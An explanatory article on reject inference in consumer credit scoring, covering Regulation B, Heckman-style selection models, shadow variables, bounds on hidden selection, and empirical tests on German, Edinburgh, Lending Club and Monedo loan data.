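US lenders often lack data on applicants' race, religion, national origin or sex. Regulation B, the federal rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally bars them from asking for it, with exceptions such as home mortgages.

Regulation B also defines an "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" credit scoring system. The system must be based on data comparing creditworthy and non-creditworthy *applicants* who applied within a reasonable preceding period. The data may cover sample groups or the whole population of these applicants. The lender must develop and validate the system with accepted statistical methods and revalidate it periodically. Only a system that meets this definition may use an applicant's age as a predictive factor, and even then it may not count old age against anyone.

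The rule refers to applicants, whereas the OCC's old bulletin referred to current customers. Read strictly, the rule describes data that no lender has. Its definition does not mention rejected applicants or require reject inference, and the term "sample groups" could be read to allow a lender to use accepted applicants as the sample. The rule also lets a lender develop a system from other lenders' credit experience, as long as it validates the system once it has enough experience of its own, which consists of the loans it chose to make.

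## A German bank's correction for hidden selection

Some statistical methods also try to estimate from the data how far a lender's choices depended on repayment. This estimate would replace the analyst's factor in parcelling. In 2013 three researchers applied such a method to a German bank's loan applications and reported that it improved forecasts of default. One of them returned to the applications in November 2026 and found that these data could hardly support an estimate.

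### Two equations with linked errors

The best-known method takes its name from the economist James Heckman. The analyst models the lender's decision and the borrower's behaviour together, with one equation for each:

d* = f₁(X₁) + ε₁, and the applicant defaults if d* ≥ 0

a* = f₂(X₂) + ε₂, and the lender accepts if a* ≥ 0

X₁ contains the recorded characteristics that matter for default, and X₂ contains those that matter for acceptance. The errors ε₁ and ε₂ cover everything unrecorded, and their correlation, ρ, measures hidden selection. If a loan officer accepts people for good reasons that are not in the file, those reasons raise a* and lower d*, so ρ is negative. Heckman's original model suits continuous outcomes. For a yes/no outcome such as default, analysts use the bivariate probit with sample selection, which assumes the two errors follow a joint normal distribution.

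In the low band of the 1,000-applicant example, the lender accepted 30% of people and 20% of those defaulted. If ρ is 0, the bad rate for the whole band is also 20%. With the same records, it is about 30% if ρ is −0.25 and about 43% if ρ is −0.5. The estimated bad rate therefore depends on how the analyst learns ρ.

The most credible way to estimate ρ is to find something that changes the chance of acceptance but has no effect on default. Suppose the lender ran short of money for a month and accepted only the 10% of low-band applicants its officers liked best, instead of 30%. The bad rate among accepted borrowers would have fallen from 20% to about 12% if ρ were −0.5, and stayed at 20% if ρ were 0. Without such a variable, the estimate of ρ depends on the assumed normal curves, which nobody can check for people without loans.

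Banasik and Crook (2007), in *Reject Inference, Augmentation and Sample Selection*, worked out that the method can help only if the lender departed from its own scoring rule for reasons that affect default and are missing from the new model. This happens when officers overrule the score on private information. If a lender instead mechanically rejects everyone with a court judgment and then leaves judgments out of its new scorecard, outcomes are still missing not at random, but the acceptance equation has no error for the default equation's error to correlate with, so the bivariate probit corrects nothing. Banasik and Crook call it paradoxical that perfect knowledge of the acceptance process rules out both this method and reweighting.

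Their own tests on a lender that had accepted nearly everyone showed only slight gains from the bivariate probit. *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (Mancisidor, Kampffmeyer and colleagues, 2019) reviews a divided literature. Some studies report better forecasts or different coefficients, depending on whether the two errors are correlated. Critics say the method fails when selection is strong, either because the correlation is high or because the lender rejected a large share of applicants, which is when lenders would most want a correction.

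### How a shadow variable works

A *shadow variable* has the opposite properties. It predicts repayment but plays no part in acceptance once repayment and the other characteristics are known. If Z is the shadow variable, the condition is

P(a | X, y, Z) = P(a | X, y).

Suppose the application form has a space for a landline number, which the loan officers ignore. In the low band, 120 accepted borrowers repaid, and 72 of them (60%) had given a landline. Of the 30 who defaulted, 9 (30%) had. Because officers paid no attention to landlines, the figures of 60% and 30% should also hold for good and bad payers among the rejected. The lender has the forms of all 500 applicants and finds a landline on 255 of them, or 51%. If q is the share of the band who would default, then

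60% × (1 − q) + 30% × q = 51%,

and q is 30%. So 150 of the 500 would have defaulted, including 120 of the 350 whom the lender rejected. It accepted 120 good payers and rejected 230, and accepted 30 bad payers and rejected 120, which makes a good payer's odds of acceptance about 2.1 times a bad payer's. The lender has estimated its hidden selection without seeing any rejected applicant's repayment record.

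The calculation depends on the gap between 60% and 30%. Suppose instead that 17 of the 30 defaulters had given a landline, or 57%, so that landlines barely predict repayment. If 295 of the 500 applicants gave one, q is again 30%. With five more landlines among the 500, q falls to zero, which is impossible because 30 people are known to have defaulted. With five fewer, it rises to 60%. If one more defaulter had given a landline, defaulters and repayers would both be at 60% and the equation would have no solution. The shadow variable still meets both conditions in principle, but a few applicants' answers can now change the estimate this much.

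### The bank's applications

The German bank had recorded 9,780 applications for consumer credit. It accepted 4,000, and 169 of those borrowers defaulted, a bad rate of 4.2%. Bücker, van Kampen and Krämer (2013), in *Reject inference in consumer credit scoring with nonignorable missing data*, put the outcome itself into the acceptance equation:

log-odds of acceptance = γ₀ + γₓ·x + γ·g,

where x stands for the recorded characteristics and g is 1 for someone who would repay and 0 for someone who would not. If γ is 0, outcomes are missing at random. If it is positive, the bank favoured good payers beyond what their files showed.

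The analyst can calculate each accepted borrower's acceptance probability for any trial values of the coefficients, since g is known for them. The analyst weights each borrower by one divided by that probability, then looks for coefficients that make the weighted average of every characteristic match its average among all 9,780 applicants. These conditions determine every coefficient except γ. The last condition comes from a shadow variable, which is left out of the acceptance equation but whose average must still match. Bücker and colleagues used the number of months applicants had lived at their current address as the shadow variable.

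They found coefficients that differed significantly from those of a scorecard fitted to borrowers alone, and they concluded that banks should not ignore refused customers. Bücker and Krämer (2011), in a working paper of the same title, had also proposed a Hausman test for whether outcomes were missing at random. Such a test compares an estimate valid only under that assumption with one valid without it, and a large difference is evidence against the assumption. The second estimate relies on the shadow variable, so the test's reliability depends on whether months at current address is a valid choice for that variable.

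### What the 2026 re-analysis found

Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, first reproduced the old results, matching all 41 coefficients of the acceptance model to three decimal places. Bücker also found two errors in the original data preparation, neither of which changes the conclusions. One swapped the oldest and youngest age groups, so that applicants of 65 and over were recorded as 17. The other listed 402 rejected applicants as having been in their jobs for 558 months instead of 9.

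The problem was the choice of shadow variable. In 2013 the researchers had picked months at current address because it was the least significant predictor of acceptance, with a p-value of 0.94. That is evidence for one of the two conditions, but nobody had checked the other, that the variable predicts repayment. Bücker measured how much it adds to a model of repayment among the 4,000 borrowers and found no detectable effect. The chi-squared was 0.33, while the conventional standard for a usable shadow variable is 10. A variable unrelated to repayment would score 0.45 or more about half the time.

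The published estimate of γ was 6.845, with a standard error of 2.987. At that estimate, a good payer's odds of acceptance would be about 939 times those of a bad payer with the same file. Bücker recalculated the range by fixing γ at many values and comparing how well the model fitted at each. The resulting 95% set for γ runs from 0.46 to 13.35, which corresponds to odds ratios from about 1.6 to about 630,000.

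Among people with identical files, a rejected applicant's odds of being a bad payer are higher than an accepted applicant's by the same multiples. If 4.2% of accepted borrowers in a group default, the bad rate among the rejected would be as follows.

| | γ | Good payer's odds of acceptance, relative to a bad payer's | Bad rate among rejected applicants with the same file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of the 95% set | 0.46 | 1.6 | 6.5% |
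| Published estimate | 6.845 | 939 | 98% |
| High end of the 95% set | 13.35 | 630,000 | over 99.9% |

At the low end, plain extrapolation would be slightly optimistic. At the published estimate, the bank's staff would have identified defaulters almost perfectly among applicants with the same recorded data. The default rate for rejected applicants could therefore be almost anything above 6.5%. The 2013 figures were not much more precise, since a conventional interval around the published estimate runs from about 2.7 to about 330,000 on the odds scale. Reporting γ and its standard error without converting them to odds makes the result look far more precise than it is.

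Bücker calculates the 95% set with a standard threshold that is not generally valid when the shadow variable is weak. He has not established how often such a set contains the true value, and he does not claim 95%. He puts more weight on how the fit changes as γ falls. The fit worsens and then levels off, and the likelihood ratio against even the most extreme negative values reaches only 6.26. Rejecting a value at the 99% level takes 6.63, so the 99% set has no lower end. It includes values that would mean the bank strongly preferred customers who would not repay.

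### New customers and existing ones

Reweighting would have had trouble with these applications even if outcomes had been missing at random. The bank accepted 63.4% of its 5,908 existing customers but only 6.5% of the 3,872 new ones, so about 250 accepted newcomers would have to represent nearly 3,900 applicants. If those newcomers defaulted at the bank's overall rate, only about 11 of them did. The lowest estimated chance of acceptance among the borrowers was 0.33%, and that borrower would count as 307 applicants.

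Analysts measure this loss with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted people who would give as much information as the weighted ones. The 4,000 borrowers have an effective sample size of 342 with weights based on recorded characteristics alone, and 154 with weights from the published model, which also depend on repayment.

Dropping the new customers raises the effective sample size to about 1,950 and cuts the largest weight to 50. But the bank already knows its existing customers fairly well and accepts most of them. Bücker notes that lenders use reject inference because of the new customers.

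### Why the bank had no better candidate

The researchers could have chosen another of the bank's 13 characteristics, so Bücker tested them all. For four of them, he could not reject the condition that they played no part in acceptance, but none of these four scored above 3.0 for predicting repayment. Only the credit bureau score passed the standard of 10, at 16.8, but it also had the third-strongest influence on acceptance.

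He argues that we should expect this of any lender with a good scorecard. Suppose the lender accepts people according to a score, perhaps with some random variation, and has built that score to predict default as well as possible from the recorded characteristics. The score then uses any characteristic that helps to predict default, so the chance of acceptance depends on that characteristic and it cannot be a shadow variable. A characteristic that plays no part in acceptance must be one that the score ignores because it does not improve the prediction.

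A shadow variable could still exist in some cases that the argument doesn't cover. If the youngest and oldest applicants both default often, a scorecard limited to straight-line effects would miss that risk, so the curved part of age's effect might qualify. The argument could also fail if the analyst cares about default over five years but the scorecard forecasts it over one year, or if the lender built the scorecard on an older and different set of applicants. Overrides by loan officers do not help create a shadow variable, because they add ways for the characteristics to affect acceptance.

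A partial gap does not help. Bücker simulated a characteristic and gradually reduced how much of its effect on repayment the scorecard could use. As long as the scorecard could use any of the effect, the characteristic improved the model of repayment only about 1.3 times as much as the model of acceptance. When the scorecard could use none of it, the ratio rose to 285 and then into the thousands. An analyst therefore has to find an effect that the scorecard misses completely. To recognise one, she would need to know how repayment really depends on the characteristics, which is what she is trying to estimate. Bücker says he does not know whether anyone can get around this circularity.

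He ran the same test on Lending Club's records for 2014, when the platform received 1,839,397 applications and funded 223,102 of them. Of those loans, 41,161 defaulted. The data set was far larger than the German bank's, but the result was worse, because all six characteristics influenced acceptance. The credit score was the best predictor of repayment, but it influenced acceptance about five times as strongly as it predicted repayment. Two characteristics predicted repayment more strongly than acceptance, but the method requires a characteristic that doesn't influence acceptance at all.

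How the credit score is coded matters a great deal. Lending Club had a hard minimum score. The lowest score among funded applicants was 662, and 66% of declined applicants scored below that. Bücker grouped the scores into bands so that the model could represent this cutoff. When he entered the score as a linear term instead, it appeared to influence acceptance about as much as it predicted repayment, which would make it look like a borderline candidate.

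These tests cannot prove that a characteristic is unusable. The analyst doesn't know whether rejected applicants would have repaid, so the tests cannot hold repayment constant. Even a perfect shadow variable will therefore seem to influence acceptance, because it is more common among good payers, who are accepted more often. When Bücker simulated data with a valid shadow variable, it predicted repayment only 1.1 to 2.5 times as strongly as it seemed to predict acceptance. His case rests instead on the finding that the characteristics that could pass as uninvolved in acceptance hardly predict repayment, and on the argument about scorecards, which explains why. He concludes only that his two datasets lack a shadow variable, not that every lender must lack one.

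### Settling for a range

Analysts can make weaker assumptions about a shadow variable if they accept a range instead of a single answer. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, used a language model's ratings as shadow variables for outcomes that some people had not reported. The ratings were only moderately correlated with the outcomes (0.29 to 0.39), but using them cut the average width of the range for the mean outcome from 2.05 to 0.23. In lending, a language model that rated applicants from their files would use the same information as the scorecard, so Bücker's objection would probably apply to its ratings.

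The alternative is to drop the shadow variable and state a limit on hidden selection. Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, a paper from November on selective labels, uses a limit called Γ (gamma). Among people with the same recorded characteristics, the odds of a bad outcome in hidden cases must be no more than Γ times the odds in observed cases and no less than 1/Γ times. If p is the observed bad rate, the hidden one must lie between

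p / [p + Γ(1 − p)] and Γp / [1 − p + Γp].

With Γ = 1, outcomes are missing at random. With no limit, the range becomes the worst-case bounds. The 1,000-applicant example gives these results.

| Γ | Bad rate among rejected, high band | Bad rate among rejected, low band | Bad rate, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 20% | 12% |
| 2 | 2.0% to 7.7% | 11.1% to 33.3% | 8.8% to 16.9% |
| 3 | 1.4% to 11.1% | 7.7% to 42.9% | 7.6% to 20.4% |
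| No limit | 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% | 4.8% to 44.8% |

The worst-case bounds allowed the high band to be riskier than the low band. With a limit on hidden selection, that is possible only if Γ is about 14 or more. A lender can therefore defend the ordering of its two bands by arguing that its officers were not that good at judging applicants, which is much easier than arguing that they had no insight at all.

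Bücker applied a similar limit to the coefficients of the German bank's scorecard, using existing customers only. Nine coefficients were statistically significant when he fitted the model to borrowers. He then allowed a good payer to be up to 1.65 times as likely to be accepted as a bad payer with the same file. Five of the nine estimates kept their sign across this range, but after allowing for sampling error only one did, the coefficient for the lowest credit bureau class. Three of the others were no longer significant even before he allowed for hidden selection, because the data are less informative about all existing customers than about those who got loans. Bücker has not verified every condition that the confidence ranges require, and he presents them as a sensitivity analysis.

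### Bounding the worst errors

Mansouri mainly studies a model's worst errors. The average error can look acceptable even if the model does very badly on a small group, and past decisions may have hidden the outcomes of just that group. He uses conditional value-at-risk, which here means the average error among the worst 5% of cases, and proves that his bounds are as narrow as the data and Γ allow. In a simulation with Γ = 2, increasing the sample from 1,000 to 100,000 cut the gap between the bounds from 0.614 to 0.147. The hidden outcomes accounted for 0.095 of the gap at both sample sizes.

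He tried the method on Lending Club's applications from 2012, of which 53,367 out of 390,644 had become loans with known results. Each error was the squared gap between the forecast probability of default and the outcome, counted as 1 for a default and 0 otherwise. Among borrowers, a logistic regression that gave defaults double weight had the lowest tail error of three models, at 0.661. When Mansouri estimated the errors for all applicants, assuming Γ = 1, this model had the highest, at 0.813, against 0.805 for an ordinary logistic regression and 0.733 for gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. This ranking is uncertain because 46% of the applicants had credit scores below 660, where Lending Club had made no loans, so Mansouri had to extend a model fitted to safer people.

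Mansouri's second test is more informative because he knew the answers. He took loans with known repayment and hid about 55% of the outcomes in 20 different ways, with hidden selection of Γ = 3. An analyst who used the correct limit on Γ could rank 37 of 60 pairs of models by their worst 5% of errors, all correctly, but could not rank the other 23. An analyst who assumed that outcomes were missing at random ranked all 120 pairs across the 5% and 10% tails and got 16 wrong. The ranges contained each model's true tail error in 11 to 14 of the 20 trials, and in 19 or 20 after he widened them for sampling error. When he assumed a Γ below 2, the unwidened ranges never contained it.

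A lender does not know its own Γ, and Mansouri says this limit has to come from knowledge of the field or from extra outcomes. He shows that the most helpful extra outcomes are those where the model's error depends heavily on whether the person defaults and the limit leaves that in doubt. When he revealed about 16% of the hidden outcomes, starting with the most helpful, the range of possible tail errors shrank by a median of 61%, compared with 16% when he chose outcomes at random. He could do this because the repayments had already happened and he had only hidden them. Mansouri says that finding out how rejected applicants would have behaved requires a causal model or an experiment. For a lender, the experiment means granting some loans that its scorecard would refuse.

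## Two lenders that saw how rejected applicants would repay

Lenders rarely run the experiment that Mansouri describes, but at least two have granted loans that they would normally refuse based on their scorecards. One, which the researchers kept anonymous, accepted nearly everyone who applied for a credit product during part of 1997. The other, the online lender Monedo, granted 1,967 small loans without scoring the applicants. Researchers used the repayment records from these loans to test reject inference against real outcomes.

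### A lender that accepted nearly everyone

The first lender occasionally accepted poor credit risks, at a cost, to collect records that needed no reject inference. It still turned some people away when they first asked about the product, but the researchers believe there were very few. Of the 12,208 people in the data, 34.6% were bad, meaning that the lender sent their account for debt recovery within 12 months. The lender also applied its existing scorecard without overrides to record whom it would normally have accepted, which was about two-thirds of the total.

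Thomas, Banasik and Crook (2003) used these data to measure how much a lender loses by fitting a scorecard only to the people it accepts. They found a minimal difference at the lender's usual cut-off. Crook and Banasik repeated the comparison with one scorecard fitted to the applicants the lender would normally have accepted and another fitted to all applicants. They tested both on 4,069 applicants they had set aside. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a scorecard rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen good payer. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The Gini coefficient gives the same information on a different scale.

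The scorecard fitted to accepted applicants had an AUC of 0.7818, against 0.7837 for the one fitted to everyone, so reject inference could have raised the AUC by only about 0.002. Banasik and Crook think the difference was small because the usual cut-off was lenient. Nearly 30% of the people above it defaulted, so the data on accepted applicants already included plenty of bad payers.

### Imposing a stricter cut-off

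To simulate a stricter lender, the researchers fitted a scorecard to the 2,540 Scottish applicants. They treated it as the lender's old scorecard and used it to rank the 9,668 applicants from England and Wales, then split the ranking into five equal bands. In the strictest version, they treated only the top band as accepted and hid everyone else's outcomes. In the next version, they accepted the top two bands, and so on.

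At each step they fitted a new scorecard to two-thirds of the "accepted" people and tested it on a third of all English and Welsh applicants, including those they had "rejected". The made-up acceptance rule used 16 characteristics, and the new scorecard used 26. The researchers left four of the original 16 out of the new scorecard, including the time since the applicant's last county court judgment, to imitate a lender whose past decisions depended partly on information that its new scorecard doesn't use.

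| Share accepted | Bad rate among accepted | AUC when tested on accepted applicants | AUC when tested on all applicants | Shortfall from the scorecard fitted to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.8% | 0.865 | 0.782 | 0.023 |
| 40% | 15.1% | 0.825 | 0.793 | 0.012 |
| 60% | 21.6% | 0.818 | 0.801 | 0.004 |
| 80% | 28.0% | 0.811 | 0.804 | 0.001 |
| 100% | 33.4% | 0.805 | 0.805 | none |

The last column shows the most that reject inference could gain. This gain grows as the lender becomes stricter, but even a lender that refuses four applicants in five loses only 0.023 in AUC by fitting the scorecard to accepted applicants alone. Testing the scorecard on accepted applicants alone causes a larger error. At the 20% acceptance rate, the test gives an AUC of 0.865 when the real AUC is 0.782. Crook and Banasik call this error the "accept analysis delusion", and here it is more than three times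 the loss from fitting.

The error looks worse if the analyst measures the share of applicants classified correctly. At the 20% acceptance rate, the scorecard was right about 89.3% of accepted applicants but only 70.2% of all applicants. Much of this difference comes from the low bad rate among accepted applicants. About 89% of the test cases in the top band repaid, so calling all of them good would have given almost the same accuracy.

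The size of the loss also depends on how the analyst builds the scorecard. The scorecards in the table convert each category of a characteristic into a single number, based on how many good and bad borrowers fall into it. When Crook and Banasik gave each category its own coefficient instead, the shortfall at the 20% acceptance rate tripled to 0.070, probably because the 139 defaulters left in the data for fitting were too few for so many coefficients.

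### How much the methods recovered

The researchers tried several ways to make up for the loss. The next table gives the percentage of all applicants that each scorecard classified correctly. The scorecard fitted to everyone classified 73.7% correctly, while labeling every applicant good would have been correct for 66.6%.

| Share accepted | Accepted applicants only | Accepted only, with corrected cut-off | Extrapolation | Reweighting | Bivariate probit | Reweighting and bivariate probit together |
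|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70.2% | 72.6% | 69.8% | 69.2% | 69.8% | 56.8% |
| 40% | 70.6% | 72.8% | 70.2% | 68.3% | 70.4% | 68.0% |
| 60% | 72.0% | 73.5% | 71.8% | 71.9% | 71.9% | 71.9% |
| 80% | 72.5% | 73.8% | 72.6% | 72.8% | 72.5% | 72.7% |

The corrected cut-off did best at every acceptance rate, although it isn't a method of reject inference. The researchers normally set each cut-off so that the scorecard labelled as many people bad as had defaulted in the data used to fit it. That suits accepted applicants but not applicants as a whole. For the third column, they kept the same scorecard and moved the cut-off to match the number of defaulters among all applicants.

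At the 20% acceptance rate, that step alone recovered 2.4 points of the 3.5-point gap between the plain scorecard and the one fitted to everyone. At 60% it recovered 1.5 of 1.7 points, and at 80% it recovered slightly more than the whole gap, which Crook and Banasik attribute to chance. A lender would therefore get most of the benefit from knowing just the bad rate of all its applicants.

Extrapolation is supposed to estimate that number, but its estimates were not accurate enough to help. Crook and Banasik call the method "both useless and harmless". With a separate coefficient for each category, extrapolation was usually better than the plain scorecard, but by less than half a point.

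Reweighting made the scorecard worse at the stricter cut-offs. At the 40% acceptance rate, it cut the AUC from 0.793 to 0.708, a loss seven times as large as the shortfall it was supposed to repair. It also stopped the analyst from making good use of the corrected cut-off. With that cut-off and a 20% acceptance rate, the reweighted scorecard classified 68.8% of applicants correctly, against 72.6% for the plain one. In slides for a later project, *Reject Inference in Survival Analysis by Augmentation*, Banasik and Crook likewise concluded that extra weight on marginal borrowers does not improve the ranking and makes it harder to find the right cut-off.

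### Why extra weight on marginal borrowers failed

Banasik and Crook traced the weights at the 20% acceptance rate, where the fitting data held 1,289 accepted applicants and 5,157 rejected ones. Their model of who got accepted put 1,122 of the accepted applicants above the cut-off, and these had to represent only 1,289 people. The other 167, who had been accepted but looked like rejected applicants, had to represent the remaining 5,157. The 37 furthest below the cut-off represented 4,641 people, or about 125 each.

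Such heavy weights were not worth the lost precision, because most of the weight went to 167 people who did not repay like the rejected applicants they represented. Seventeen of the 167 defaulted, a bad rate of 10%, about the same as among the other accepted applicants. The real bad rate among the 5,157 was 39%.

The bivariate probit detected almost no hidden selection to correct. The estimated correlations between its two errors ran from −0.01 to −0.10, and none was distinguishable from zero. The made-up rule used four characteristics that the new scorecard lacked, but they left no detectable link between the errors. The bivariate probit therefore changed the AUC by no more than 0.0002. When the researchers added weights to it at the 20% acceptance rate, the estimated correlation jumped to −0.99, and the resulting scorecard classified only 56.8% of applicants correctly, far fewer than if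 it had classified everyone as good.

These tests cover one credit product in one country in 1997, and Banasik and Crook allow that reject inference may work well elsewhere. The acceptance rule was a formula, so no loan officer was using information missing from the file. They point out that the methods they tested leave nothing to the analyst's judgement. They did not test parcelling, in which the analyst picks a factor. They add that even where a lender's own records suggest that reject inference would help, the lender can't measure the benefit without knowing how rejected applicants would have repaid.

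Using information from other lenders may work better than mechanical methods. Crook and Banasik cite a test in which Ash and Meester used credit bureau records to see how rejected applicants for business leases had repaid elsewhere. At every approval rate, the estimated bad rate was considerably closer to the true one than it was without reject inference.

### Monedo's random sample

Monedo lent small sums online to customers in Spain. Kozodoi and colleagues, three of whom worked there at the time, studied 59,593 applications from 2013 to 2019. The lender had accepted 39,579 of them with its scorecard and rejected 18,047. It had granted the other 1,967 at random, without scoring them. The researchers had 2,409 characteristics for each application, including bank transactions, the device used to apply and the time taken to fill in the form. A loan counted as bad if the borrower fell behind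 for at least three consecutive months.

The bad rate was 39% among the accepted applicants and 66% in the random sample. The scorecard therefore helped the lender pick safer borrowers, but this meant the lender's records covered a much safer group than its applicants as a whole.

The data probably include only some of the applicants Monedo rejected. The counts of accepted and rejected applications imply an acceptance rate of 69%, but Kozodoi and colleagues say elsewhere that Monedo historically accepted 20% to 40% of applicants. At a 69% acceptance rate, the two bad rates would also imply that 125% of rejected applicants defaulted, which is impossible. At 20% to 40%, if the random sample reflects the same population, between 73% and 84% of rejected applicants would have defaulted.

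### Labelling a few rejected applicants

Kozodoi and colleagues propose one method for building a scorecard and another for checking it. The first, *bias-aware self-learning* (BASL), builds on self-learning, a machine learning technique that works in rounds, much as CI-EX does, and each time adds the labels the model is most confident about to the data. Self-learning can go wrong with rejected applicants because the model is least reliable, and often overconfident, for people unlike the borrowers it was fitted to. Early mistakes then affect later rounds.

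BASL adds several safeguards. It first drops the rejected applicants least like the accepted ones, judging similarity by how easily random splits of the data isolate each applicant. It can also drop those most like the accepted ones, who add little information. On Monedo's data, the best setting dropped only the least similar 1%.

In each round, the analyst draws 30% of the remaining rejected applicants at random and forecasts their risk with a logistic regression. She labels the safest 1% good and the riskiest 2% bad, and leaves the rest unlabelled. The bad share is larger because rejected applicants probably default more often than accepted ones. She labels only about 160 people in the first round. She then fits the scorecard with gradient boosting, a stronger method, on the accepted applicants and the newly labelled ones. She stops after five rounds, or earlier if the scorecard stops improving.

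The two models serve different purposes. Logistic regression can extend a trend beyond the range of the data, but the decision trees in gradient boosting cannot. Boosting also tends to produce forecasts too close to 0 or 1, which overstate how certain the outcome is.

BASL labels only a small share of rejected applicants because heavier correction adds noise. In simulations, labelling every rejected applicant made the training data match the applicant population almost exactly, but often didn't improve the scorecard. The best scorecards used labels for about 3% to 9% of rejected applicants.

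### How the scorecards compared

Kozodoi and colleagues compared BASL with eight other corrections and with a scorecard that ignored rejected applicants, testing all of them on the random sample. One measure of practical interest to a lender is the average bad rate if it accepts the 20% to 40% of applicants whom the scorecard rates safest, so lower is better. The last column gives each method's average rank over four measures.

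| Method | AUC | Bad rate among those it would accept | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.8166 | 22.1% | 1.72 |
| Parcelling | 0.8038 | 24.0% | 3.83 |
| Reweighting | 0.8040 | 23.5% | 3.91 |
| Two-step Heckman model | 0.8034 | 23.8% | 4.03 |
| Ignoring rejected applicants | 0.7984 | 23.9% | 4.12 |
| Hard cut-off augmentation | 0.8033 | 24.6% | 4.84 |
| Labels from credit bureau ratings | 0.7978 | 25.1% | 5.69 |
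| Bivariate probit | 0.7444 | 30.2% | 8.53 |
| Bias-removing autoencoder | 0.7304 | 30.6% | 8.77 |
| Labelling all rejected applicants bad | 0.6676 | 31.4% | 9.56 |

Only four methods had a better average rank than ignoring rejected applicants, and three of those were barely better. Labelling every rejected applicant bad was the worst choice, even though most of them probably would have defaulted. The autoencoder is a neural network that compresses applicants' characteristics into a form in which accepted and rejected applicants look more alike, but it lost too much information in the compression. Reweighting did better here than in Edinburgh, but its gain was small.

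The researchers tried parcelling with factors of 1, 2 and 3. They got the best results with 1, which leaves the forecast risk of rejected applicants unchanged. This fits with Monedo's fully automated loan approvals, since no officer was adding private judgement that a higher factor would need to reflect.

BASL beat the plain scorecard by 0.018 in AUC. For every 100 loans granted, it would have approved about two fewer bad ones. Its gain over every other method was statistically significant on three of the four measures, but the researchers calculated the uncertainty by refitting the scorecards and resampling the same 1,967 people 100 times. A single AUC from a sample this size has a standard error of about 0.01 by a common approximation. Comparing two scorecards on the same people is more precise, but parcelling, reweighting and the two-step model differed so little that they could easily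 rank in a different order at another lender.

The Monedo data include no equivalent of the Edinburgh scorecard fitted to all applicants, so we don't know how much of the loss from fitting only to accepted applicants BASL recovered there. Kozodoi and colleagues estimated this share in a simulation in which 70% of applicants were bad and the lender accepted 15%. On average, fitting the scorecard only to accepted applicants raised the bad rate among the people it would accept by six percentage points, and BASL reversed about a quarter of that increase. The gain disappeared when the acceptance rate rose above about 20%, though they say this limit would be higher if more of the applicants were good payers. The Edinburgh shortfall also shrank as the lender accepted more people.

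### Checking a scorecard with assumed outcomes

The second method, *Bayesian evaluation*, estimates how well a scorecard would perform on all applicants. It needs accepted applicants with known outcomes, rejected applicants from the same period, and a prior probability of default for each rejected applicant. The analyst uses these probabilities to draw a random good or bad outcome for each rejected applicant, then calculates the performance measure on accepted and rejected applicants together. She repeats this until the average of the results settles.

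Kozodoi and colleagues suggest basing the prior on the scores the lender gave applicants when it rejected them, or on scores from its current scorecard. The analyst may first have to convert the scores into realistic probabilities. The mix of accepted and rejected people must also match the mix among applicants, which would be a problem for a lender that has deleted some of its rejected applications.

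In the example of 1,000 applicants, the AUC among the 600 borrowers is 0.70 and the bad rate is 8%. If the analyst used the scorecard's own forecasts of 4% and 20% as the prior, Bayesian evaluation would give an average AUC of about 0.69 and a bad rate of 12%. These are the right answers if outcomes are missing at random. If the officers had private knowledge and 40% of the rejected low-band applicants would have defaulted, the right answers would be 0.74 and 19%. The Bayesian estimate of the bad rate would then be closer than the 8% among borrowers but still much too low, and its estimate of the AUC would be slightly further off than the borrowers' 0.70.

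The method comes close to what Ehrhardt and colleagues called deceptive, measuring accuracy against outcomes that the analyst has inferred. It is particularly risky when a lender uses it to choose between scorecards, because a prior taken from the old scorecard may favour a new one that agrees with it. Unlike most researchers, Kozodoi and colleagues could answer this objection by comparing each estimate with the scorecard's performance on the random sample.

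The next table gives the typical size of the error in each estimate (the root mean squared error). The Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome.

| How the analyst checks the scorecard | Error in AUC | Error in Brier score | Error in bad rate among those it would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| On accepted applicants only | 0.1234 | 0.0306 | 0.0356 |
| On accepted applicants, reweighted | 0.1277 | 0.0348 | 0.0315 |
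| Doubly robust estimate | not available | 0.0506 | 0.1167 |
| Bayesian evaluation | 0.0111 | 0.0073 | 0.0130 |

Bayesian evaluation cut the error in the AUC by about 90%. Reweighting, the textbook correction when outcomes are missing at random, hardly helped. The doubly robust estimate combines weights with a model of the scorecard's errors, and in theory it is correct if either part is. It did worst, partly because the researchers had to use thousands of characteristics to predict the scorecard's errors on rejected applicants from its errors on accepted ones.

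The prior does not have to be very good. In simulations, Kozodoi and colleagues made it less accurate by flipping outcomes at random or by shifting all the probabilities up or down. Even when they made it much less accurate, the estimates were better than those from accepted applicants alone. But these tests measure how much a wrong prior affects the estimates when the truth is known. A lender without a random sample can't tell how wrong its own prior is.

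### Why the check is worth more than the scorecard

On Monedo's data, correcting the scorecard added 0.018 to an AUC of about 0.80, while correcting its evaluation removed an error of about 0.11. In the simulation, fitting the scorecard to accepted applicants raised the bad rate by six percentage points, but evaluating it on them gave a forecast bad rate of 1.4% when the true rate was 21%. Bayesian evaluation reduced the typical error by 54%, while BASL recovered a quarter of the loss.

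Part of the reason is that improving a scorecard requires correctly inferring which kinds of people default where the lender has few or no loans, while improving a check mostly requires correctly inferring how many people default at each level of risk. In Edinburgh, too, most of the loss in classification came from not knowing the overall bad rate, and very little came from wrong coefficients.

Barakova, Glennon and Palvia reached similar results in *Sample selection bias in acquisition credit scoring models* with a different kind of data, a nationally representative sample of credit bureau records. They found that ignoring rejected applicants made forecasts significantly less accurate but had little effect on how well the scores separated good borrowers from bad. They also found that checking scores only on accepted applicants can be misleading.

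Kozodoi and colleagues add that the check matters commercially because lenders use it to decide how many people to accept. They assumed an average loan of $375 with 17.33% interest, figures from the US payday loan market, not from Monedo. If the lender recovers half of what a defaulter owes, it makes about $65 on a good loan and loses about $155 on a bad one, so it breaks even at a bad rate of about 30%. The plain scorecard's bad rate on the random sample was 24%, close enough to that limit that a lender that underestimates the bad rate by a few points may accept many people on whom it loses money.

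They compared two improvements on this basis. Using BASL instead of the plain scorecard added $2.97 per loan. Using Bayesian evaluation instead of one of the other checks to choose what share of applicants to accept added $29.27, which they describe as an 8% improvement in profit.

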